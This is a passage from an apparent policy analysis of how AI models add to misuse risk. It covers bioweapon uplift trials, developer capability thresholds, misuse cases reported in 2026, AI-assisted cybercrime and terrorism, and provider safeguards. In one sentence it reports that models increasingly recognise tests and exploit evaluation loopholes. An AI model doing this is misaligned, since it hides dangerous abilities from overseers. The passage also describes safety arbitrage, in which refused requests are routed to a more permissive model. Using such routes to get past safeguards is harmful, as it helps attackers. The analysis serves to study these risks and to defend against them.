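The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes layered safeguards to keep AI agents within the law, uses the same multiplication and warns that correlated failures erode the protection. If two barriers each stop 90% of attackers and fail independently, 1% get through both. But if one attacker in ten is skilled enough to pass either barrier and the others can pass neither, the second barrier stops no one who passed the first, and 10% get through.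 With a correlation of 0.5 between the two failures, 5.5% get through. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends dividing the safeguards among different mechanisms, models and organisations, so that one mistake is less likely to defeat them all.

AI could itself create such correlations if the same model that gave an attacker technical advice also made the later stages easier. The Federation of American Scientists gives a related caution about security analysts' standard formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. It treats the formula as a guide to thinking, not a literal equation, because the three factors are not independent. Attackers adapt to defences, and AI may increase all three factors at once.

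Some critics conclude that efforts to prevent misuse should not concentrate on the AI stage. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* argues that safety depends mostly on the setting in which people use a model, and that even a "safe" model can help a malicious user who hides that setting from it. The technology blog Educated Guesswork considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users, who can turn to open models, and recommends dealing with the effects of misuse further downstream. In the formula, s is zero at the AI stage for these users, so the stage drops out of the product and only the remaining barriers can stop them. For everyone else, the AI stage still multiplies the protection. If it stops only half of the less skilled attackers, it halves the number of them who reach the next barrier.

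The later barriers are more effective for some technologies than for others. Bostrom calls restricting access to materials and instruments a great way to reduce some threats, but it fails when the necessary ingredients are already widely available, like the glass, metal and batteries in his imaginary bomb.

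## How much AI helps people who want biological weapons

An AI provider with poor safeguards adds to the danger only if its model gives attackers something they lack. Few groups outside governments have tried to hurt people with biological agents, and most of them failed. Their failures offer some clues about what such groups lack. Since 2024, researchers have also tried to measure AI's contribution directly.

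### What past attackers achieved

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, made the most ambitious known terrorist attempt to use biological weapons. In the early 1990s it had assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and members who had studied science at university. It tried several times to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but investigators have not linked any deaths to those attempts. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon instead and killed more than a dozen people.

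Followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh had a more modest aim, to keep residents of a small town in Oregon from voting in a county election, and came closer to achieving it. In 1984 they caused an outbreak of food poisoning there that made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The deadliest case was the anthrax letters posted to American politicians and journalists in 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. A committee of the US National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. Al-Qaeda began work on biological weapons in Afghanistan before 2001 but never used one.

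If the FBI was right, one specialist with years of training and legitimate access to a laboratory killed more people with a biological agent than a rich organisation with its own staff. No criminal or terrorist is known to have started an epidemic, the kind of harm that could make a single success a worldwide catastrophe, so estimates of how likely this is rest on indirect evidence.

### What held them back

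The usual explanations for such a short list are a lack of knowledge, hands-on skill, materials or intent. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises skill and the kind of organisation that maintains it. Much of a good laboratory worker's skill is tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down, such as how to tell from the look of a sample that something has gone wrong. People learn it from colleagues over months or years, which is hard to do in a secretive group with a strict hierarchy. This would explain why Aum's money, books and graduates were not enough.

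But Aum may instead have failed because its members made mistakes that an experienced adviser would have caught. If anyone with an internet connection can now consult such an adviser, Aum's failure is a poor guide to the next group's chances. Attackers also need suitable material and equipment, which a scientist in a biodefence laboratory has at work and an outsider must find. They also have to want a biological weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, a September 2026 commentary from an American non-profit organisation, notes that biological weapons are unpredictable and slower than other weapons. The commentary is about states, but a terrorist who wants a visible result on a chosen day has at least as much reason to prefer a bomb.

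| Main constraint in the past | What AI would change |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | A great deal, as soon as models give expert advice |
| Hands-on skill | Only as much as a model can teach the skill or make it unnecessary |
| Materials | Little, unless the model also makes them easier to obtain |
| Intent | Little, unless the project starts to look easier and attracts more people |

An attacker has to pass all of these barriers, so more than one of the explanations can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the groups that try have enough knowledge, 5% of those have enough skill, and 20% of those can get what they need. One group in 500 then succeeds. If AI raises the share with enough knowledge to 80%, the success rate quadruples to one in 125. Any particular group will still almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of twenty such groups succeeds rises from 4% to 15%.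 AI can therefore add substantially to the risk even if skill remains the main obstacle.

Researchers can study how much AI helps in three ways. They can test what a model knows, which shows how much it could help someone able to use it. They can give the model to one group and withhold it from another, which measures uplift directly, but only for those people, those tasks and that model. They can also monitor what customers do, which shows who is actually trying to get biological weapons. However, monitoring doesn't show what those customers would have achieved without AI, and it misses everyone the provider fails to notice.

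### Tests of what models know

The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and colleagues published in 2025. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images. Each question lists several statements, and a candidate earns credit only for selecting all the true ones and no others. A blind guess succeeds about one time in 16 when there are four statements, and about one time in a thousand when there are ten.

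Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the test, scored 44% and did better than 94% of the experts. This weakens the older assurance that models only repeat textbooks, because the questions were about troubleshooting, which people normally learn in the lab. The comparison somewhat overstates the models' advantage, though, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. A virologist with a failed experiment can spend a week on it and ask colleagues for help.

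The test also measures what the model can do alone, without a human user. Experts wrote the questions in technical language and supplied the relevant facts, and a beginner may not know which facts are relevant. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that novices may be unable to recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. A high score is therefore better evidence that the model could help a trained scientist than that it could help a novice.

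### Trials with written plans and computer tasks

The first public trials with people, in 2024, found little evidence that AI helped. RAND, a research organisation, had small teams pose as attackers and plan a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave 100 people, half biologists with doctorates and half students, written tasks about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

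Anthropic's 2025 trial had a different result. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that May, the company gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without its usual safeguards. The internet group's plans scored 25% on average, and the Claude Opus 4 group's scored 63%. Each group had only eight to ten members, so a few unusually able or lazy people could have changed the average a lot. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and nobody had to carry out any of the plans. Even so, the result helped persuade the company to release the model under stricter protections than any model before it.

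In February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues published a larger study of computer-based tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. ("Dual-use" describes knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons.) The researchers gave novices difficult biology problems from eight collections, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did a single long task, either with AI or without it. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

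The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four collections with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. But the models often did better still on their own. Zhang and colleagues infer that the novices were not getting the best out of the models. If so, uplift could grow without any new model, as people get better at using existing ones. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

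The estimate has several weaknesses. In the written part, ten people each answered many questions, so a few individuals strongly affect the result. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. Some found questions from two of the public collections posted online. Other flaws probably made AI's effect look smaller. In one long task, for example, the organisers gave the novices the key scientific paper, which must have helped those without AI most. Errors seem unlikely to explain the whole fourfold difference. But that difference is in how well people answered questions, and a person can answer a question correctly without being able to do what the answer describes.

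### A trial in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do the laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The novices had five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, without using any dangerous pathogen. They received training only in safety and the basics of using AI. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial measured how much they could help a novice, not how much help an ordinary customer would have received. The staff who judged the results did not know which novices had used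 AI.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks. Almost nobody managed it.

| Share completing the three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The experts overestimated how well beginners would do with the internet. They also expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no visible difference. This is probably the most uncomfortable result in the field for anyone who relies on expert opinion to judge the danger.

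The detailed results are more favorable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In the most basic biological task, growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a gap just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, at 80% against 63%. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group had reached that step. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

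The effect of such a multiplier on the overall risk depends on how many people are trying. If twenty groups each have a 1% chance of success without AI, multiplying each group's chance by 1.42 raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 18% to 25%, and multiplying by 2.62 raises it to 41%. Nobody knows whether a multiplier measured in a student laboratory carries over to an attack. Small gains could also compound, since a gain of 1.42 at each of three independent stages would nearly triple the chance of completing all three. But the trial's estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, slightly lower than for a single typical task, so it shows no sign of compounding.

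Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Novices apparently learned physical techniques more easily by watching someone than by reading a description, as the tacit-knowledge account predicts. The models also made mistakes in the task that depended most on exact technical detail. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them. How much a person used the models did not predict success in growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to them.

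A null result from a trial this small cannot rule out a substantial effect. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the standard formula, the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 250 to 320 people in each group, three to four times as many as took part. In other respects the trial was easier than real life. It supplied the laboratory and materials, split the project into separate tasks and simplified some of them, and participants did not have to hide their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from the most advanced models.

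The two trials of February 2026 used models of the same generation and people with similarly little experience. AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks but had at most a modest effect on their laboratory work. The trials used different measures, so their results are not strictly comparable, but the gap is what one would expect if the models of 2025 had removed much of the knowledge barrier but little of the skill barrier.

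### The developers' thresholds

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before this kind of evidence exists for it. They compare its test results with capability thresholds they set in advance, and they apply stronger safeguards if it reaches one. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower concerns help with existing weapons, and the higher concerns help with new ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

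The other leading developers have similar schemes. OpenAI uses the label "High" for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It first applied the label to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, then to GPT-5 the next month. It called the ChatGPT Agent decision a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind reported in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning mark, which the company sets below its threshold to allow time to prepare.

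These judgements mean that a company could not rule out a danger, not that anyone has shown it exists. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The laboratory trial later found no clear effect from models of that generation, including some that their developers were already treating as past the threshold for extra safeguards. The precaution was still reasonable, because a company that waited for trial results before adding safeguards would have had its model on sale for months without them.

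Tests may also understate the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement of Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, quotes a safety expert who fears such a jump, a "Mythos" moment for biology. The phrase is a reference to the Anthropic model that proved very good at finding flaws in software.

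The minimum rule applies only once at least two suppliers have models over the threshold. By the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each had models that they treated as over the lower threshold or could not show to be under it, and Google had one at the warning mark. If the companies' caution was justified, a misuser could already choose between suppliers. Otherwise, the minimum rule will start to apply later, once models give real uplift.

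### The misuse cases of September 2026

Until September 2026, almost all public evidence about biological misuse of AI came from tests. That month, two companies described cases from their own services. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, includes one incident, in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days later, describes five cases in more detail, without naming the people, institutions or countries.

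All five of Anthropic's cases involved working scientists whose research could have been used for medicine or weapons. They reached Claude from places where the company does not offer it.

- In the first, a reseller's platform served dozens of life scientists, some with military links. Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a funding application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. The platform's developer had arranged for another company's model to take requests that Claude refused.
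- In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on an animal virus with pandemic potential. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models kept the work on its weakest ones, and the company judges that the help was mostly clerical.
- In the third, a customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire application for research on a family of viruses in about an hour. The filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
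- The last two concerned toxins that do not spread from person to person. Both researchers described mainly medical goals, and the filters mostly did not interfere, since Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons of catastrophic power.

The first case is direct evidence of safety arbitrage, which until then was mostly a prediction. Claude refused a request, and an intermediary sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts and told other laboratories and governments, but the operator was back within days. In the second case, a researcher moved from one company's well-guarded models to its less guarded ones. Those were also less capable, so the researcher gained less by switching. How much protection Claude's refusal gave in the first case depends on whether the competitor's model was also less capable, which is not public.

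None of the five cases involved a terrorist group or a novice. The scientists already had training, colleagues and, in some cases, access to specialised laboratories, and a lack of these held Aum back. The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether AI can turn an amateur into an attacker. They are better evidence about how much AI helps trained people, whom the trials have largely neglected. That help ranged from tidying documents to real research assistance. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

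### Why intent was so hard to judge

Anthropic did not assert that any of the scientists meant harm. A study of how a virus evades the immune system can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus, and the early work looks much the same in either case. The Nuclear Threat Initiative concludes that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's purpose. Anthropic tried to learn more about purpose by combining technical signs, such as whether the pathogen could cause a pandemic, with social ones, such as the institution behind the work and whether the researcher was hiding something. Scientists themselves may not know the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

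Concealment is weaker evidence of harmful intent than it seems, because a scientist in a country where Anthropic offers no service has to hide their location to use Claude at all, even to write a lecture. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in a thousand biologists who ask sensitive questions means harm, and that a given set of warning signs appears in 90% of the harmful cases and 5% of the innocent ones. Fewer than 2% of the people who show those signs would then mean harm. Any provider that looks for a rare kind of customer faces this problem. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

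Outsiders who had read the cases before publication were less hesitant. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who spoke of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" and wanted only trusted researchers to have such models. Anthropic did not go that far. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether the research was meant for weapons, though he found such work at a military institution concerning. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly headed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, feared that bad actors would hide behind seemingly legitimate research, a concern that applies whether or not these particular scientists were developing weapons.

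The published cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and a provider can see only what happens on its own service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer won't appear in any company's report. Crude attempts, like the one Google found, are easier to recognise because the user states the aim, and Anthropic considers that openness a sign of low sophistication. These five or six cases therefore can't be used to estimate how many people are trying.

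### Null results and newer models

Sceptics can point to the most realistic published trial, in which novices with the best models of the day, no safety filters and a free laboratory did no better at the whole task than novices with a search engine. No known biological attack has depended on AI, either. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, accepts the sceptics' central point that a model can write a research protocol but cannot carry it out, and that an attacker still needs equipment, a laboratory and made-to-order DNA.

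One reply is that the trial tested models from the summer of 2025. The newest of them arrived only in its last weeks, its results appeared six months after it ended, and developers released several generations of models over the following year. Earlier trials give this reply some support. In 2024 they found no significant effect even on written tasks, but by 2025 AI was multiplying novices' scores on such tasks several times over. Laboratory performance may improve later in the same way, but nobody has shown that better written answers eventually lead to better laboratory skills. Models that can watch a video of somebody's work and correct it would lower the skill barrier more directly than text does, and so would automated laboratories, which do the handling themselves.

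Researchers also disagree about whom to test. Hong and colleagues excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience because the worry at the time was about complete beginners. But someone with a biology degree and a few years of laboratory work already has part of the tacit skill, and can judge a model's suggestions and ask for better ones. If AI helps such people more, as OpenAI's 2024 study weakly suggested, the null result for beginners does not cover the more dangerous group. There are far fewer trained biologists than beginners, and hardly any of them want to cause a catastrophe, but each one who did would start much closer to success.

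New evidence could settle part of this question. Panjabi proposes deciding in advance which observations should count as an alarm and what response each should trigger. His team did this in 2023, when it agreed that only sustained spread between people would make a cluster of bird flu cases an emergency. For AI he names three observations: a person without advanced expertise using AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement, an order for a dangerous genetic sequence that an AI had designed, and proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. His list does not include a model correctly answering a dangerous question. The trials of 2025 produced none of the three observations, though the laboratory trial was too small to have reliably detected the third.

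Safeguards are justified even on models that nobody has shown to help people make biological weapons, because an epidemic could result if the sceptics are wrong and the restrictions come too late. Unnecessary restrictions would delay biologists and prevent some useful research, but companies can lift them when better evidence arrives. Getting that evidence requires researchers to keep repeating the trials with larger groups, current models and participants who already have laboratory experience, and the case for the safeguards depends on their doing so.

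## Cybercrime, chemical attacks and other serious harms

Biological weapons dominate the debate about AI misuse because one release could spread to every country. But criminals and terrorists use AI far more often for other purposes. Whether the least careful AI supplier matters as much for these harms depends on how far the damage from a single success can spread, how well people can contain or repair it, and how much the same AI helps defenders.

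### Documented cybercrime

Researchers can count the victims of cybercrime, but they have to rely mostly on tests to study biological weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic described a hacker who had used Claude against at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare, emergency services and government. According to Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime*, the hacker threatened to publish stolen personal data and demanded six-figure ransoms from some of the organisations. Anthropic concluded that criminals were no longer using AI models only for advice, but also to carry out sophisticated attacks.

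Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and that about 560 of them had used AI to write malware or similar tools. The count excludes accounts that Anthropic didn't catch and misuse of other companies' models.

The September 2026 report with the five biological cases also describes break-ins that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected state spies carried out some of them, and the table lists four by criminals and activists.

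| Attacker | Organisations affected | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | About 200, all customers of one software company | Nearly all the work |
| Affiliates of the same group | Thousands, all customers of another software company | Helped the attacker understand the company's systems and copy its data |
| A French-speaking political activist, working alone | At least 14 of 42 targets in and around European politics | Helped write the tools and ran much of the operation |
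| A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies, attacked in four days | Adapted one method to each target |

In these cases AI mainly supplied labour. Humans still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the stolen data. Most of the methods were familiar, such as using stolen passwords, but one person could now run many break-ins at once, and some took only two or three hours. The lack of hands-on skill that hampers novices in a biology laboratory matters much less in cybercrime, because a model that can operate a computer can carry out much of the work itself.

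Nobody has measured how many of these victims would have escaped harm without AI. Groups like ShinyHunters were stealing data on a large scale before they had AI, and Anthropic selected these cases as its most notable. The activist and several of the criminals used access codes stolen from Anthropic's paying customers to run their attacks, so even a careful provider's safeguards depend partly on how well its customers protect their accounts.

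### Separate harms and shared software

The harms from most cybercrimes are separate and add up. When criminals steal one company's customer records, other companies usually keep theirs, so the total damage grows with the number of successful criminals. The earlier example had nine careful AI providers and one that stops only half of attempts, with a fifth of misusers seeking out the weak one. About 147 of every 1,000 criminals would get help in that case, compared with 500 if all ten providers were as weak. The nine careful providers therefore keep about 350 of every 1,000 criminals from getting help, even though any determined criminal can avoid them.

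The sum rule no longer applies when many organisations depend on the same software. If 200 companies each have an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year, about two of them lose their data in an average year, and it is practically impossible for all 200 to lose it in the same year. If all 200 instead keep their data with one software supplier that has a 1% chance of a breach, the average is still two, but there is now a 1% chance that all 200 lose their data at once. A company's own precautions do little to prevent this. If it depends on ten such suppliers, any of which could expose it, its yearly risk is almost 10%, and an attacker who can choose will start with the weakest of the ten. The two ShinyHunters cases in the table followed this pattern.

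An attack on infrastructure can also harm others besides the direct victim, because hospitals and shops need electricity and payment systems. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan gives the example of a hard-to-stop, AI-assisted attack on a utility or bank that destabilises a country's energy or financial system. The disaster would usually be confined to one country. To hurt the whole world, the attack would have to exploit software or equipment that many countries share.

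Cyberattacks are also easier to recover from than epidemics. Engineers can disconnect infected machines and restore the data from backups, and the fix for a software flaw works on every copy of the program. But the French-speaking activist tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would have brought the infection back. The activist also took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform, and nobody can make that information secret again.

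### The restricted release of Mythos

Defenders who find a flaw in a widely used program first can fix it for everyone before attackers exploit it in many places. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders this head start, offering Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding such flaws, to selected organisations instead of the public. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. The head start lasts only until another developer builds a comparable model or somebody steals Mythos.

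Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compares the competing interpretations of Anthropic's figures. By 2 November the project had recorded 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, the freely available code that many commercial products also rely on. Outside security firms had checked about 6,400 of them, and Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had published fixes for 629. These figures exclude fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, and outsiders cannot count those fixes.

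The harshest assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. It counts only 217 fixes, or 0.6% of the findings, and calls the result a staggering failure. KIberblick explains that 217 counts the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's register, while 629 also includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. About one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported has been fixed, which is still slow for a project meant to stay ahead of attackers.

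VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the rest are much use to attackers. But attackers would also have exploited very few if defenders had found and fixed the flaws first, so we can't tell from the low number whether the programme was successful.

The quality of security reports evidently varies from project to project. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic, of which 19 were not security flaws and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, received 372 reports in one night and spotted no false alarms among them (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*). The April version of the Firefox browser alone included 271 fixes for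 flaws that Mythos had found. Projects also differ in how many people are available to deal with the reports. Firefox has a large staff, whereas one person maintains radare2 as a hobby.

Anthropic says that human checking limits the pace. In October it began letting maintainers request scans, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who asked. These maintainers get the information sooner but have to check it themselves. Delay is risky because other people may find the same flaws. Between September and November, the number of findings listed as duplicates in Anthropic's register rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck had warned that this would happen if flaws waited too long for repair. If some of the other finders are attackers, the defenders' head start is shrinking.

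The restrictions may have kept criminals away from the model. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models, though it could have missed some. The Russian-speaking criminal in the table tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. But a restricted release also creates a weakest-link problem, because every organisation with access is another possible way in. If each of 50 partners had an independent 1% chance per year of letting an intruder reach the model, there would be a 39% chance per year that at least one would. With 200 partners, roughly the number after the expansion that Poireault's article mentions, the chance would be 87%. The real chance per partner may be much lower, but each new partner increases the risk as well as the number of defenders.

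### Bombs, chemicals and attack planning

The evidence that terrorists use AI has grown quickly. In May 2025, according to the journalist Georgie Koithara, a United Nations report found no confirmed case of AI use in a terrorist attack. By October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute, had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Its analysis, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), also describes interviews by Cambridge University researchers with members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, who said they use AI "a lot", including to make their explosives more powerful.

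In September 2026 FAR.AI held an event in New York alongside the UN General Assembly, where UN officials, AI developers and counterterrorism experts discussed radicalisation and weapons of mass destruction. FAR.AI's summary, *AI-enabled terrorism* (2026), asserts that terrorists increasingly use language models to develop weapons and plan attacks. It cites a newspaper article on Boko Haram, which probably draws on the same interviews. The event shows that the UN and the developers take the problem seriously, but it adds little independent evidence.

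An attacker's use of AI does not prove that AI made the attack more dangerous. In January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, and police called it the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. He might have found similar advice with a search engine, as earlier bombers did. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the American think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

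Would-be attackers can find a model that will help. ICCT cites a test by Tech Against Terrorism in which a third of 27 models gave useful answers to terrorism-related requests. Someone who tried three of these models at random would have a 72% chance of getting help from at least one. The weakest supplier therefore matters for bombs too. But a bomb harms the people near it, so each plot that a careful company prevents saves lives whatever its competitors do.

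Several writers argue that developers and governments neglect such attacks because they worry too much about pandemics. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) objects to the focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". Making a chemical weapon or a bomb involves different technical steps from making a virus, so testing whether a model can help with a virus reveals little about whether it can help with the others. Hersman and Nelson say that some companies publish results for pandemics but not for chemical or improvised explosive attacks, and warn that someone who explores a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Aum Shinrikyo moved in the opposite direction, turning to a chemical weapon after its biological attempts failed, but its case also shows that one group may pursue both.

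Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) extends the argument to ordinary guns and explosives, which terrorists already use to kill thousands of people every year. It compares the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14 people, with the Paris attacks of the same year, which killed 130, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. This probably overstates the role of information, since the Paris attackers also belonged to an organisation with money, weapons and trained fighters. The broader point that attacks with ordinary weapons are already frequent is stronger.

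A rough calculation shows that the disagreement is about how much AI raises the chance of a pandemic. Suppose conventional terrorism kills 8,000 people a year and AI raises that by a tenth, or 800 deaths. Suppose AI also adds a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a pandemic that kills ten million people, which is 1,000 deaths a year on average. The two dangers are then about equally serious, but if the chance of the pandemic were ten times higher or lower, one would clearly outweigh the other. Nobody knows that chance to within a factor of ten, so developers have good reason to test for both, especially as a test for chemical or explosive attacks costs little compared with training a model.

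Chemical attacks fall between bombings and pandemics in the harm they can do. A chemical agent can kill many people in a crowded place, but it does not spread from person to person as a virus does, so the damage depends on how much the attackers make and where they release it. Breaking Defense points out that the worst chemical attack by terrorists killed fewer people than many bombings. Even so, AI companies and government institutes now treat a major AI-assisted chemical attack as a credible concern, alongside cyber and biological attacks, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026).

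Before a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI's automated systems noticed worrying behaviour by the future attacker and banned the account. The attacker got round the ban and carried out the shooting. HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot* blames the lack of any arrangement for turning a company's warning into action by the authorities. This weakness has nothing to do with careless competitors. A refusal or a ban may only delay a person who is planning violence, but the police often have a realistic chance of stopping a local attack if somebody tells them in time.

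### Fraud and the overall comparison

Fraud is probably the most common of these crimes and the least like a weakest-link problem. Each victim loses money separately, so every provider that turns fraudsters away reduces the total losses, which may be very large. Criminals can use AI to impersonate a colleague convincingly or write a different message to each of thousands of targets. Anthropic's cases include a network of fake dating apps. Banks can sometimes block or refund a payment, and can use AI to spot suspicious ones.

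| Harm | Can one success hurt the whole world? | Can people contain or repair it? | Do defenders gain from the same AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack that starts a pandemic | Yes | Only with difficulty once it spreads | Yes, but vaccines and treatments take time |
| Cybercrime against one organisation | No | Mostly, but stolen data cannot be made secret again | Yes |
| Attack on shared software or infrastructure | Possibly, if many countries depend on it | Usually, though repairs can be slow | Yes, if they fix flaws before attackers use them |
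| Chemical attack | No | The area affected is limited, but deaths and some injuries are permanent | A little |
| Bombing or shooting | No | The area affected is limited, but deaths and some injuries are permanent | A little, mainly in detecting plots |
| Fraud | No | Often in part | Yes |

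## Controls on hosted models and their customers

The company that runs the model is often the first barrier to any of these harms. It can check a customer before the first request, inspect each request and answer, and act on the account afterwards. The leading developers describe roughly the same stages.

| Stage | What it is for | What it costs legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Keep out customers from places the company does not serve, and make it harder to return after a ban | Personal details and some delay |
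| Trained refusal | Makes the model itself decline dangerous requests | Some harmless questions go unanswered |
| Filters | Catch dangerous requests and answers that the model would have let through | More harmless questions fail, sometimes in the middle of a task |
| Monitoring | Reveals patterns across many conversations that no single request would show | The company keeps their conversations and may read them |
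| Suspension | Ends the customer's access | Some lose their accounts by mistake |
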